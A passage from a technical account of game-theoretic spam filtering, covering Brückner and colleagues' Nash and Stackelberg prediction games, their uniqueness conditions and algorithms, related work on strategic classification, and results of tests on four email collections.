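$J^{(1)}$ contains the second derivatives of the losses. Split $v$ into a part $v_0$ for the learner and a part $v_i$ for each message. If the second derivatives are equal, the constants $r_i$ make the two players' contributions match, and

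$$v^\top J^{(1)}v=\sum_{i=1}^n c_{L,i}\,\ell_i''\,(v_0^\top\dot x_i+v_i^\top w)^2\ \ge\ 0.$$

$J^{(2)}$ has the guaranteed minimum curvature of the penalties on its diagonal and the slopes of the losses off it. Let $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_G$ be the smallest curvatures of the two regularisers before multiplication by $\rho_L$ and $\rho_G$, and let $\tau$ be the largest possible value of $\tfrac12|\ell_L'+\ell_G'|$. Brückner and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues of the symmetric matrix $J^{(2)}+J^{(2)\top}$, after a rescaling that does not affect their signs. By working with a symmetric matrix, they avoided the mistake of 2009. All the eigenvalues are positive if

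$$\rho_L\,\rho_G\ >\ \frac{\tau^2}{\lambda_L\lambda_G}\sum_{i=1}^n c_{L,i}\,c_{G,i}.$$

$J^{(3)}$ contains the penalties' curvature beyond the guaranteed minimum. It is positive semidefinite, but multiplying its rows by unequal constants $r_i$ could change that if the penalty for changing one message depended on the changes to others. The proof therefore requires either that each message's penalty be independent of changes to the others, or that $c_{L,i}=c_{G,i}$ for every message, which makes every $r_i$ equal to 1. The sum of one positive definite matrix and two positive semidefinite matrices is positive definite, so Rosen's criterion gives a unique equilibrium.

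### What the conditions mean in practice

Brückner and colleagues call the requirement of equal second derivatives "a crucial restriction". Two functions with the same second derivative differ only by a straight line, so for each label the sender's loss must equal the learner's loss plus a linear function of the score. The logistic losses meet this requirement, since $\log(1+e^{z})=\log(1+e^{-z})+z$ on spam and the two losses are identical on legitimate mail. The players' interests can still differ through the message weights and the penalties, and Brückner and colleagues rely on this to keep the game from becoming zero-sum. But the learner cannot choose a real spammer's losses, and if they follow a differently shaped curve, the theorem does not guarantee a unique equilibrium, although the game may still have one.

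If a sender can change messages easily, $\rho_G$ is small, and the learner must penalise large weights more heavily to meet the bound on $\rho_L\rho_G$. Brückner and colleagues find this intuitive, because a filter should not fit old mail closely if future mail will look very different. In the example with three equilibria, the product is 0.01, well below the 1 that the bound requires.

They regard the condition on transformation costs as a technical limitation. The condition holds for any cost that sums a separate distance for each message, such as the squared distance. A spammer who rewrites a template and then sends thousands of copies has a different kind of cost, incurred once for all the copies. The theorem covers that case only if the learner and the sender give every message the same weight.

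### Nash logistic regression

Nash logistic regression uses the logistic losses and squared penalties from the start of this account. The penalties have $\lambda_L=1$ and $\lambda_G=1/n$. The slopes of the losses add up to a number between −1 and 1 for spam and between 0 and 2 for legitimate mail, so $\tau$ is less than 1. The equilibrium is therefore unique if

$$\rho_L\,\rho_G\ \ge\ n\sum_{i=1}^n c_{L,i}\,c_{G,i}.$$

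With equal weights, every $c$ is $1/n$, the sum is $1/n$, and the condition becomes $\rho_L\rho_G\ge 1$. Unequal weights can make the condition looser or much tighter. If both players put half their weight on the same 4 messages out of 400 and spread the rest evenly, the product must be at least about 25. If they put that half on different messages, a smaller product is enough.

Legitimate mail accounts for most of the bound, even though the two players agree about it. Their slopes are equal on legitimate mail and add up, while on spam they have opposite signs and partly cancel. Counting the two classes separately in the same proof gives a weaker condition. With equal weights and a share $s$ of spam in the sample, a product of $1-\tfrac34 s$ is enough, which is 0.5 when two-thirds of the sample is spam.

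### The Nash support vector machine

The logistic loss is never completely flat, so every training message has some influence on the weights of the filter. In a support vector machine, the hinge loss is exactly zero for messages that are safely on the right side, and these drop out of the solution. Brückner and colleagues wanted the same property without the kink, and constructed what they call the trigonometric loss:

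$$\ell_t(z,y)=\begin{cases}-yz & \text{if } yz<-s\\[2pt] \dfrac{s-yz}{2}-\dfrac{s}{\pi}\cos\!\Big(\dfrac{\pi}{2s}\,yz\Big) & \text{if } |yz|\le s\\[6pt] 0 & \text{if } yz>s\end{cases}$$

Here $s>0$ is the width of the smoothing, not the share of spam. The loss is proportional to the score for a clear mistake and zero for a clearly correct decision, and a piece of a cosine curve joins these two straight lines. The second derivative is $\tfrac{\pi}{4s}\cos(\tfrac{\pi}{2s}z)$ inside the smoothed band and zero outside. It falls to zero at the band's edges, so it is continuous, and it does not depend on the label.

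The sender's loss is $\ell_t(z,-1)$, which treats every message as legitimate, so the second derivatives are equal, as required. The bound is the same as for Nash logistic regression, but the product must strictly exceed it because $\tau$ can now reach 1.

### Two ways to compute the equilibrium

If the players take turns making their best responses, they may not reach an equilibrium. The spammer and filter of Dalvi and colleagues, for example, alternated between the same two states. Both algorithms in the 2012 paper take smaller, controlled steps instead.

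The first one, a revised version of the 2009 method, measures how far a pair of actions is from equilibrium with the Nikaido-Isoda function. For any current pair, this function adds up what the players would save by changing their own actions while everyone else stays put. Its largest value over all such changes is

$$V(w,\dot x)=\max_{w',\,\dot x'}\Big\{\theta_L(w,\dot x)-\theta_L(w',\dot x)+\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\big[\theta_G(w,\dot x)-\theta_G(w,\dot x^{(i)})\big]\Big\},$$

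where $\dot x^{(i)}$ is the current sample with only message $i$ replaced by its new version from $\dot x'$. $V$ is never negative, and it is zero exactly at an equilibrium. In the one-message example, the mismatched pair of $w=0.61$ and $\dot x=0.80$ has $V\approx3.1$, because the learner could save 0.12 and the sender 2.97.

Finding an equilibrium thus means minimising a single function, $V$. In each round, the algorithm computes the best responses to the current pair and moves towards them. It tries the full step first, then a fifth of it, then a twenty-fifth, and so on until $V$ falls enough. Because $J_r$ is positive definite, some step in this direction lowers $V$ unless the current pair is already the equilibrium.

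This usually takes only a few rounds, but each round requires solving several optimisation problems. The second algorithm, a modified extragradient method, needs only gradients and projections back into the allowed sets. It works directly with Rosen's inequality, $g_r(a^*)^\top(a-a^*)\ge0$. It takes a trial step from the current pair $a$ against the pseudo-gradient to a point $\bar a$ and computes the pseudo-gradient there. It then moves from $a$ in the direction opposite to $g_r(\bar a)$.

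This move is just long enough to reach the plane through $\bar a$ perpendicular to $g_r(\bar a)$. By monotonicity, the equilibrium lies on or beyond this plane, so every round brings the pair closer to the equilibrium. But the method often needs several thousand rounds, and Brückner and colleagues could not say which algorithm was faster overall. The line search took up to 150 times as long as training the corresponding ordinary baseline.

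Plain projected gradient steps, an even simpler method, would converge in theory. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* notes that they approach the equilibrium at a linear rate if the game is strongly monotone, meaning that the product in Rosen's criterion exceeds a fixed multiple of the squared distance between the two pairs. The 2012 conditions imply strong monotonicity because the action sets are compact. But if those sets are very large, the safe step size may be too small to be practical.

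### The convergence test

Brückner and colleagues used emails from a commercial provider to check how much the bound matters. The emails contained 541,713 distinct terms, so a sender who could freely rewrite 400 messages would choose more than 200 million numbers. They assumed that every rewritten message is a combination of the training messages, which reduces each message to 400 coordinates and the sender's action to 160,000 numbers.

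They gave all messages equal weight and set $\rho_G$ to 1, 4, 16 or 64. For each value, they chose $\rho_L$ so that the product $\rho_L\rho_G$ was above the bound of 1, equal to it, or below it by various factors. In each of ten repetitions, they drew 400 emails, ran the extragradient method from a random start until it converged, and ran the line search on the same emails from a different start. They then measured the distance between the two weight vectors.

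The two algorithms always found the same filter, to within numerical accuracy, when the bound held and when the product was too small by a factor of up to 4. With larger violations, some runs did not converge or began to approach different equilibria. The paper's text gives 8-fold and 16-fold violations for these failures, but the plot's legend lists 16-fold and 64-fold, so the exact size of violation at which they begin is uncertain.

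Agreement between two algorithms does not prove that there is only one equilibrium, and Brückner and colleagues allow that a second one may exist but be hard to find. For a 2-fold violation, the milder bound above nearly settles whether the equilibrium is unique, since 65% to 77% of the mail in their collections was spam. The equilibrium filter differed from ordinary logistic regression in every run, by a distance of 0.01 to 2. In their later comparisons on spam, the Nash filter usually performed better than logistic regression.

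## The learner moves first: the Stackelberg prediction game of 2011

Spammers can test a filter before launching a campaign, so Brückner and Scheffer proposed in 2011 that the learner commit to a filter and plan for the sender's best response to it.

The Stackelberg game requires less of the sender than a Nash game does. Under the assumptions that Brückner lists, the sender only has to respond to a filter it can see, and does not need to know the provider's costs or work out an equilibrium.

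Commitment also removes the problem of choosing among several equilibria. In the one-message example, the learner's cost at the three Nash equilibria ranged from 0.03 to 0.37. A learner who commits would choose a weight of about 0.49, and the sender would respond by lowering the feature from 14 to about 9.2. The learner's cost would then be 0.023, slightly lower than in the best of the three equilibria. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cites a general version of this advantage, which von Stengel and Zamir proved in 2010. They showed that a leader who may commit to a random mix of actions does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour.

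### Why bilevel programs are hard

The learner's problem is the bilevel program $\min_w\max_{\dot x\in S(w)}\theta_L(w,\dot x)$, where $S(w)$ is again the set of the sender's best responses. Jeroslow proved in 1985 that even linear bilevel programs are NP-hard. In *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025), Sugishita and Carvalho showed that these programs remain hard when the leader controls only one number between 0 and 1. Their proof starts from the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables makes a logical formula true. They built a follower whose optimal response consists of the base-3 digits of the leader's number. As that number moves from 0 to 1, the follower's response covers all $2^n$ assignments, so finding the leader's best number determines whether the formula can be true. The same construction proves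 that the pessimistic version is NP-hard.

Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024) proved in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* that bilevel programs can be as hard as minimising discontinuous functions, even when they have no constraints and their functions are infinitely differentiable. They concluded that the follower's problem itself needs some regularity.

General-purpose methods usually replace the follower's problem with its optimality conditions and solve the result approximately. Brückner and Scheffer objected that these methods handled only small problems and might not even reach a local optimum. They looked instead for a case where the sender's response changes smoothly with the filter.

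### From a bilevel program to one equation per message

Suppose the transformation cost is the squared distance, the sender's loss is convex and differentiable in the score, and the sender can move feature vectors anywhere. Changing a message at right angles to $w$ leaves its score alone but still adds to the transformation cost, so the sender moves each message only along $w$. The calculation confirms this. At the sender's optimum, the gradient for message $i$ is zero:

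$$c_{G,i}\,\ell_G'(w^\top\dot x_i,y_i)\,w+\frac{\rho_G}{n}(\dot x_i-x_i)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \dot x_i=x_i+\tau_i w.$$

The number $\tau_i$ measures how far the message moves, and a negative value lowers its score. The new score is $w^\top x_i+\tau_i\|w\|^2$. Putting this back into the gradient condition gives one equation in one unknown:

$$\tau_i=-\frac{n}{\rho_G}\,c_{G,i}\,\ell_G'\big(w^\top x_i+\tau_i\|w\|^2,\;y_i\big).$$

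The unknown appears on both sides, but there is always exactly one solution. The slope of a convex loss never falls as the score rises, so the right-hand side never increases with $\tau_i$, while the left-hand side does. The learner can therefore solve a single-level program:

$$\min_{w,\tau}\ \sum_{i=1}^n c_{L,i}\,\ell_L\big(w^\top x_i+\tau_i\|w\|^2,\,y_i\big)+\frac{\rho_L}{2}\|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to the equation for each }\tau_i.$$

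For the 400 emails of the convergence test, the sender's choice shrinks from more than 200 million numbers to 400.

The theorem requires the map $\phi$ from raw messages to feature vectors to be surjective, which means that every point in the feature space corresponds to some possible message. Brückner and Scheffer's own emails violate this condition, because the two recorded each word only as present or absent. In his dissertation, Brückner therefore calls the single-level program a relaxed version of the original problem.

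The map does not have to be one-to-one. Two emails with the same words in a different order have the same features, and the sender may be indifferent between them. The filter gives both the same score, so the sender's choice does not affect the learner, and the maximum over the sender's best responses can be dropped.

Brückner and Scheffer also showed how to train the filter without listing features. They write $w$ as a weighted sum of the training messages, so the program needs only a kernel, a function that measures how similar two messages are.

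They did not get a convex problem. The product $\tau_i\|w\|^2$ prevents the objective and the constraints from being jointly convex in $w$ and $\tau$. They used solvers that repeatedly replace the problem with a simpler approximation, such as sequential quadratic programming, which needs a twice differentiable loss for the learner and a three times differentiable one for the sender. These solvers look for a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum. It may be only a local minimum, in which case the filter is not a Stackelberg equilibrium. (For squared losses, later researchers found ways to compute the global solution.)

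### Linear, logistic and worst-case senders

With the linear loss $\ell_G(z)=z$, the sender gains equally from every point taken off the score. The slope is always 1, so $\tau_i=-nc_{G,i}/\rho_G$ and no equation remains to be solved. If all messages have equal weight, every score falls by the same amount, $\kappa=\|w\|^2/\rho_G$. A learner with the hinge loss then has zero loss on a message when

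$$y_i\,(w^\top x_i-\kappa)\ \ge\ 1.$$

Before the change, spam must score at least $1+\kappa$ and legitimate mail at most $-(1-\kappa)$. With $\|w\|^2=4$ and $\rho_G=10$, for example, the margins are 1.4 for spam and 0.6 for legitimate mail. These are the constraints of the support vector machine with uneven margins, which Li and Shawe-Taylor published in 2003 for classifying Chinese documents. As the penalty on the sender's changes grows, $\kappa$ goes to zero and the constraints become those of the ordinary support vector machine.

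The sender's response lowers all scores equally, so it does not change the ranking of the messages. The learner's defence amounts to a stricter threshold. It separates the old mail at a score of $\kappa$ but blocks everything above 0. Even this simple game is not convex, because $\kappa$ grows with $\|w\|^2$ and a larger $\kappa$ reduces the loss on legitimate mail.

The linear sender pays to lower the score of messages that were already getting through. The logistic loss $\log(1+e^z)$ largely corrects this, because it is nearly flat at low scores. The equation for each message becomes

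$$\tau_i\big(1+e^{-w^\top x_i-\tau_i\|w\|^2}\big)+\frac{n}{\rho_G}\,c_{G,i}=0.$$

With equal message weights, $\rho_G=1$ and $\|w\|^2=4$, the logistic sender lowers a blocked message's score from 2 to 0, but lowers the score of a message already at −2 only to −2.35. The linear sender would lower both scores by 4. The logistic equation has no simple closed-form solution, so training takes longer, but the logistic version did best overall in Brückner and Scheffer's spam tests.

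A worst-case sender has the loss $\ell_G=-\ell_L$. The theorem fails here because a function and its negative are both convex only if the function is linear. The original bilevel program can still be simplified. As in the Nash game with opposite losses, the sender maximises the learner's loss minus the transformation cost. If a fixed limit $r$ on the distance each message can move replaces the squared penalty, the two levels merge into a min-max problem, and the hinge loss turns into

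$$\max\big(0,\;1-y_iw^\top x_i+r\|w\|\big).$$

This is a variant of Teo and co-authors' support vector machine for invariances. The limit and the penalty, which Brückner treats as interchangeable, are equivalent only when the filter is held fixed. The limit that matches a given penalty grows with $\|w\|$, so fixing the limit in advance produces a slightly different game.

### The solution concepts on one data point

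A regression example with a single data point, constructed for this comparison, shows how the solutions differ. The feature starts at $x=1$. The learner wants the prediction $w\dot x$ to be 1, and the data generator wants it to be 0:

$$\theta_L=(w\dot x-1)^2+0.25\,w^2,\qquad \theta_G=(w\dot x)^2+(\dot x-1)^2.$$

The data generator's move satisfies $\tau=-w\dot x$, so its best response is $\dot x=1/(1+w^2)$. The table lists the outcome after the data generator responds to each of three choices of $w$.

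| Method | Weight $w$ | Feature after response | Prediction | Learner's cost | Data generator's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.422 | 0.39 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium | 0.642 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.400 | 0.29 |

Ordinary training assumes that the feature stays at 1, and so expects a cost of 0.20 instead of the 0.422 it gets.

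The Nash learner correctly predicts that the feature will be 0.5, yet it does worst. It treats that value as fixed, and for a fixed feature a larger weight brings the prediction closer to 1. But the data generator responds to a larger weight by shrinking the feature further. With this response, the prediction is $w/(1+w^2)$, which reaches its maximum of 0.5 at $w=1$. Near that maximum, increasing the weight barely raises the prediction, while the penalty $0.25w^2$ keeps rising. The Stackelberg learner accepts a prediction 0.05 lower and cuts its penalty from 0.25 to 0.10. Ordinary training beats Nash here only because its mistaken forecast of the feature happens to lead it to a smaller weight.

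This ranking holds only if the data generator sees the filter. If it had already settled on a feature value of 0.5, the Nash weight would give the lowest loss, 0.50, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training and 0.56 for the Stackelberg weight.

The result of worst-case training depends on how far the attacker is allowed to move the feature. If the feature can end up anywhere between 0 and 2, the worst-case learner chooses $w=0$ and has a loss of 1, because an attacker who sets the feature to 0 makes any weight useless.

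Regular retraining leads to the Nash result. A learner that starts at 0.80 and refits to the changed data moves to 0.98 and then almost to 1, while its cost after each response rises from 0.422 towards 0.500. In the literature on performative prediction, a model is called stable if retraining leaves it unchanged. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the general rule that a stable model never has a lower cost after deployment than the optimal model, which corresponds to the Stackelberg solution.

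Without the term $0.25w^2$, the game has no Nash equilibrium. The learner's best response to any nonzero feature is then $w=1/\dot x$, which makes the prediction exactly 1. Combined with $\dot x=1/(1+w^2)$, this requires $w=1+w^2$, which no real number satisfies. The feature cannot be 0 in equilibrium either, because the data generator never chooses 0 against a finite weight. Repeated retraining would take the weight from 1 to 2, 5, 26 and beyond. Capping the weight at 10 restores an equilibrium, but the weight there is 10 and the learner's loss is 0.81. A learner that commits to its weight first chooses $w=1$ and has a loss of 0.25.

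Retraining is not guaranteed to converge when the data react too strongly to the model. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that finding even an approximately stable model is then, in general, as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, a problem with no known efficient method. Finding a stable model becomes this hard only slightly beyond the point where the convergence guarantee ends.

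The example also shows how the Stackelberg learner can get stuck in a local minimum. With a penalty of $0.01w^2$ instead of $0.25w^2$, the best weight is about 0.96, where the learner's objective is 0.26. The objective has a second minimum near $w=-4.7$, where its value is 1.67 and the prediction has the wrong sign. A descent method that starts at $w=-3$ and takes small steps converges to this second minimum.

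### Who leads in practice

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) took the learner's lead further by having the learner publish its classifier. They argued that secrecy is not a robust defence, since a classifier may leak and outsiders can often infer it from its decisions, and that regulation sometimes requires openness. Leaks and inference are risks in spam filtering as well as in lending or school admissions, but the point about regulation applies less to spam, where providers have no general duty to publish their filters.

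Their main positive result concerns separable costs, where the cost of a change depends only on the difference between a value assigned to the new state and one assigned to the old. Their example is a school that has noticed that pupils from homes with many books do better. If admission is worth 2 to a family and a book costs 0.04, a family will buy up to 49 books to get in. A school that wants to admit only families who originally owned more than 100 books can therefore demand 150. Families with 101 or more will buy what they lack, and the rest will buy none. The school loses no accuracy by announcing its rule, but a family that already qualified with 120 books must buy 30 more to get in.

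For separable costs, Hardt and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy. They measured accuracy on the whole population, while Brückner and Scheffer defined their equilibrium on the training sample. The algorithm does not solve Brückner and Scheffer's game, because the squared distance used there is not separable. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues proved that even getting close to the best accuracy is NP-hard.

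Hiding the classifier can also hurt the learner. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models applicants who arrive one at a time and respond to a weighted average of past classifiers because they cannot see the current one. An applicant who can see that no feasible change will help keeps their true features, which the learner then observes. If applicants have to guess, they may change anyway, and the learner can't tell which of several original profiles they had. In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows by a factor equal to the number of profiles that applicants can make look alike, or by a factor that rises with the length of their memory. These bounds are for the least favourable sequence of applicants, so they don't show that secrecy usually hurts the learner.

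*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021), by Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, argues that the learner may not lead, because the order of play depends on who adapts faster. If a filter stays in place for months, spammers respond to it and the provider leads. If the provider retrains every few hours and spammers change their templates once a week, the spammers in effect choose which retrained filter they will face, so they lead. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues assumed this second order of play, and Brückner and Scheffer rejected it. Ride-sharing drivers have deliberately taken the lead in this way, by logging off together until the pricing algorithm raised fares.

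Zrnic and colleagues proved that both sides can prefer the agents to lead. In their linear regression example, agents want a high prediction and can shift their features by a total distance of up to $B$. Take $B=2$, true coefficients of length 1, and leave out the unavoidable noise:

| Who leads | Size of shift | Learner's weight, as a share of the true coefficients | Learner's loss | Agents' gain |
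|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 2 | 1/5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Agents | 1 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Agents who follow use their whole budget, and the learner protects itself by giving the features little weight. Agents who lead know that a larger shift would make the learner rely on the features even less, so they make a smaller one. Zrnic and colleagues proved a similar result for logistic regression, where neither side does worse when the agents lead. They found the same in simulations that replaced the budget with a squared penalty, which makes the agents much like the linear sender above.

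The opposite holds in the one-point example. If the data generator leads, it chooses a feature of 0.5, the learner replies with $w=1$, and each player's cost is 0.50, as in the Nash equilibrium. Both do better when the learner leads, with costs of 0.40 and 0.29. The better order therefore depends on the cost functions, and a provider cannot assume that faster retraining will help.

Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, found a case in which lenders do worse by adapting faster than loan applicants. They simulated many lenders, each with a medium or a strict threshold, and applicants who gradually adapt to them. Reliable applicants can make an extra effort to meet a strict threshold, while unreliable ones can fake their data, which fools only the medium lenders. When lenders adapted five times as fast as applicants instead of equally fast,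 the share of starting points that led to medium lenders accepting fakers rose from 30% to 52%. With the simulation's payoffs, a lender earns 9.5 per applicant in this outcome, compared with 17 when all lenders are strict and reliable applicants have adapted.

Couto and colleagues suggest that their result differs from that of Zrnic and colleagues because they model a whole population of lenders. Their equations also suggest that lenders who adjust quickly don't stay committed to strict thresholds. A strict lender turns away good customers until those customers have adapted, and these lenders relax their thresholds before that happens.

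## Tests on email spam, 2011 and 2012

Brückner and Scheffer tested their Stackelberg filters on four collections of real email in 2011. Brückner and colleagues tested the Nash filters on the same collections in 2012.

| Collection | Emails | Distinct terms | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 169,612 | 541,713 | June 2007 to April 2010 |
| Mailing lists | 128,117 | 266,378 | April 1999 to May 2006 |
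| Private mail | 108,178 | 582,100 | August 2005 to March 2010 |
| TREC 2007 | 75,496 | 214,839 | April to July 2007 |

The mailing-list collection combines messages from public lists with spam from a spam trap, a set of addresses that exist only to attract spam. The private collection contains the researchers' own mail and newsletters, and TREC 2007 is a public benchmark.

Both papers used nearly the same design. The researchers sorted each collection by date and trained every filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest part, which in 2011 was the first 4,000 emails. They repeated the training 20 times with new samples. They then split the later mail into 20 consecutive slices and measured how well the 20 versions of each filter did on each slice. Every message had the same weight in both players' cost functions.

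The tests scored each filter by its F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of blocked mail that is spam) and recall (the share of spam that the filter blocks). With spam at 65% to 77% of the mail, a filter that blocked everything would score between 0.79 and 0.87. The F-measure also gives equal weight to blocked legitimate messages and missed spam, although providers consider blocking legitimate mail far worse.

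### Against a simulated sender

Nobody knows whether real spammers play a Nash equilibrium, so Brückner and colleagues also simulated a sender who does. The learner and the sender each got a separate sample of 400 old emails. The learner trained an ordinary filter and a Nash filter on its sample, while the sender computed the equilibrium from the other sample and changed its messages accordingly. The researchers ran both filters on the sender's messages before and after the change and averaged the F-measure over 100 repetitions.

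| Collection and model | Ordinary, no attack | Nash, no attack | Ordinary, attack | Nash, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, logistic regression | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists, logistic regression | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private, logistic regression | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007, logistic regression | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |
| Provider, support vector machine | 0.955 | 0.939 | 0.928 | 0.939 |
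| Mailing lists, support vector machine | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.961 | 0.976 |
| Private, support vector machine | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.932 | 0.936 |
| TREC 2007, support vector machine | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.960 | 0.968 |

On the provider's mail, the attack raised the mistakes of ordinary logistic regression from about 17 to about 35 in 400 messages. Nash logistic regression made about 30 with or without the attack. Under attack, the Nash filters were significantly better on all four collections.

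Without an attack, the game models were usually worse. On the provider's mail, the F-measure of Nash logistic regression is 0.033 lower when the sender is passive and only 0.013 higher when the sender attacks, so its average is higher only if attacks occur more than about 72% of the time. On the mailing lists, that threshold is 14%.

The protection had the largest downside on the provider's and the private mail, where the modelled sender also changed messages the most. Against Nash logistic regression, the sender added or deleted about 54 words per spam message on the provider's mail and 36 on the private mail, compared with 26 on TREC 2007 and 20 on the mailing lists. It changed fewer than two words per legitimate message in every collection. The sender's penalty was the same throughout, and Brückner attributes the differences to the learner's penalty, which was set by cross-validation separately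 for each collection.

All the mail in this test came from the same period, so the drop in performance must come from the attack. But the sender minimises exactly the cost function that the learner assumed, an advantage that Dalvi and colleagues also gave their filter. The sender also chooses its changes for a Nash filter, even when it faces an ordinary one. A spammer who could see the ordinary filter would choose different changes and might do more damage.

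The Nash filter's advantage may not carry over to other attackers. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) tested filters on TREC 2007 against an attacker who knew the filter and changed the words with the largest weights. A worst-case support vector machine was more robust than an ordinary one, but the Nash support vector machine was not.

### On later mail

For the real mail, the researchers compared filters in pairs on each slice and counted a win when the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. Four collections with 20 slices each gave 80 comparisons per pair. In 2012, Nash logistic regression beat ordinary logistic regression in 59 comparisons and lost in 5. The Nash support vector machine beat the ordinary one 65 to 2 and Nash logistic regression 30 to 22.

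These margins are far too wide to be due to chance, since two equally good filters would differ significantly in only about 4 of 80 comparisons. But the 80 comparisons are not independent, because the same 20 versions of a filter are tested on every slice of a collection. The counts also don't measure the size of a difference, so a small but consistent advantage can score as high as a large one.

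Brückner and colleagues compared the Nash version of the support vector machine with one that used the same smoothed loss but was trained on the original messages instead of the transformed ones. The Nash version beat it 74 to 2, so the smoothed loss alone does not explain the advantage. Training on the modelled sender's changes evidently helped.

The 2011 counts include the Stackelberg filters, which are named here after the modelled sender's loss function. Each entry gives the wins and losses of the filter in that row.

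| Filter | Against logistic regression | Against ordinary support vector machine | Against support vector machine for invariances | Against Nash logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash logistic regression | 72–0 | 72–0 | 40–6 | – |
| Stackelberg, logistic | 57–5 | 69–6 | 30–18 | 16–14 |
| Stackelberg, linear | 48–6 | 54–6 | 23–20 | 17–33 |
| Stackelberg, worst-case | 29–0 | 50–8 | 10–39 | 2–57 |

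Brückner and Scheffer point out that the Stackelberg filter with a logistic sender had more wins than losses against every rival. However, it beat the Nash filter in only 16 comparisons and lost in 14, with no significant difference in the other 50. The Nash filter had the better record across all rivals, with 288 wins and 41 losses, compared with 243 wins and 62 losses for the Stackelberg filter.

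The worst-case Stackelberg filter did better than the filters that did not model the sender, but clearly worse than the other game models. This result supports the argument that a learner should model the sender's own interests. It is weaker evidence against worst-case training in general, because the support vector machine for invariances, also a worst-case method, beat the worst-case Stackelberg filter 39 to 10.

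Results for worst-case methods also varied a lot between versions of the experiments. The 2011 paper used a support vector machine for invariances whose attacker rescales features. The 2012 experiments used a version whose attacker removes up to 25 words from each spam message. In Brückner's dissertation, the worst-case Stackelberg filter beat that version 36 to 24.

In the published 2012 paper, Nash logistic regression beat the word-removal version of worst-case training 57 to 5. In the preprint, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer had instead used the original feature-deletion method of Globerson and Roweis, which Nash logistic regression beat 22 to 4. The counts against the ordinary filters were the same in the preprint and the published paper. The Nash filter therefore beat both variants of worst-case training, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the variant.

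Even the ranking of the ordinary filters reversed between the two years. Logistic regression beat the ordinary support vector machine 44 to 6 in 2011 but lost to it 40 to 2 in 2012, perhaps because the tuning differed.

### Evasion or ordinary change

Unlike the simulated attack, the later mail is real, but senders wrote all of it before the researchers trained their filters, so nobody could have been reacting to those filters. Spammers may well have been reacting to other filters of the time. The test therefore measures how well a filter copes with several years of change, whatever caused it. It cannot show whether the Nash or the Stackelberg model describes spammers better, and the near tie between them is unsurprising.

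Some of the change was probably not evasion. In another experiment on the same collections, Brückner gave the learner 400 unlabelled emails from each slice, so that it could put more weight on old messages resembling the new ones. This did not significantly improve on ordinary logistic regression, except on the mailing lists. Brückner suggests that later spam may advertise something else, such as drugs instead of watches, so that no old spam resembles it.

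A filter that relies on a few words about watches will fail when a spammer switches from watches to drugs, even if the spammer is not trying to evade it. Training against the modelled attack may help by discouraging this reliance. If so, the Nash and Stackelberg filters could do well on later mail even though their model of the sender is wrong.

TREC 2007 is consistent with either interpretation. It covers only three months, and the game models had little advantage on it. Brückner and colleagues believe that its old and new messages followed nearly the same distribution.

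### The sender's penalty and uniqueness

All of these filters require the learner to choose $\rho_G$, the strength of the sender's penalty for changing messages. Brückner and colleagues tested whether they could choose it using recent mail. They trained Nash logistic regression on 400 of the 2,000 oldest emails, tried different settings on 400 of the next 2,000, and compared the results with those on all later mail.

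This worked for the learner's own penalty, $\rho_L$, whose best value on the held-out mail was close to its best value on later mail. But $\rho_G$ had almost no effect on the held-out F-measure, and the researchers concluded that $\rho_G$ is difficult to estimate without labelled mail from the future or some other knowledge of the sender. In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer had tuned both penalties by cross-validation within the 400 old training emails. Those emails contain even less information about how senders will change, so the chosen $\rho_G$ probably reflected little about how real spammers behave.

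In their remaining 2012 experiments, Brückner and colleagues fixed $\rho_G$ at 8 for Nash logistic regression and at 2 for the Nash support vector machine, which generally did best on held-out mail across many values of $\rho_L$. With equal message weights, their theorem guarantees a unique equilibrium if $\rho_L$ is at least 0.125 for logistic regression, or above 0.5 for the support vector machine. Because half of each training sample is spam, the weaker condition that counts the two classes separately lowers these limits to about 0.08 and 0.31.

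It is unclear whether the best filters met these limits, because the paper does not list the values of $\rho_L$ that the tuning selected or say that the search kept to values satisfying the bound. It only marks the bound in a plot of performance against both penalties. At least one reported experiment lies outside the guaranteed region. The researchers set $\rho_L$ to 0.0025 when they counted the words that the sender changes at different values of $\rho_G$. At $\rho_G=8$, the product of the penalties is 0.02, which is one-fiftieth of the required minimum. Some runs in the convergence test failed at smaller violations of the bound.

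This does not invalidate the results on later mail, because a filter's F-measure does not depend on whether another equilibrium exists. But it weakens the case for expecting the sender to play the matching strategy. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* argues that enforcing uniqueness may be counterproductive, because stronger penalties restrict the learner or the modelled attacker and can loosen the filter's boundary around legitimate mail.

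### More data and longer training

Both papers varied the training sample from 50 to 3,200 emails on the provider's collection, and the game models' advantage over the ordinary filters shrank as the sample grew. This may be because a larger sample already contains more of the variety that the modelled sender would otherwise supply, though neither paper tested this explanation.

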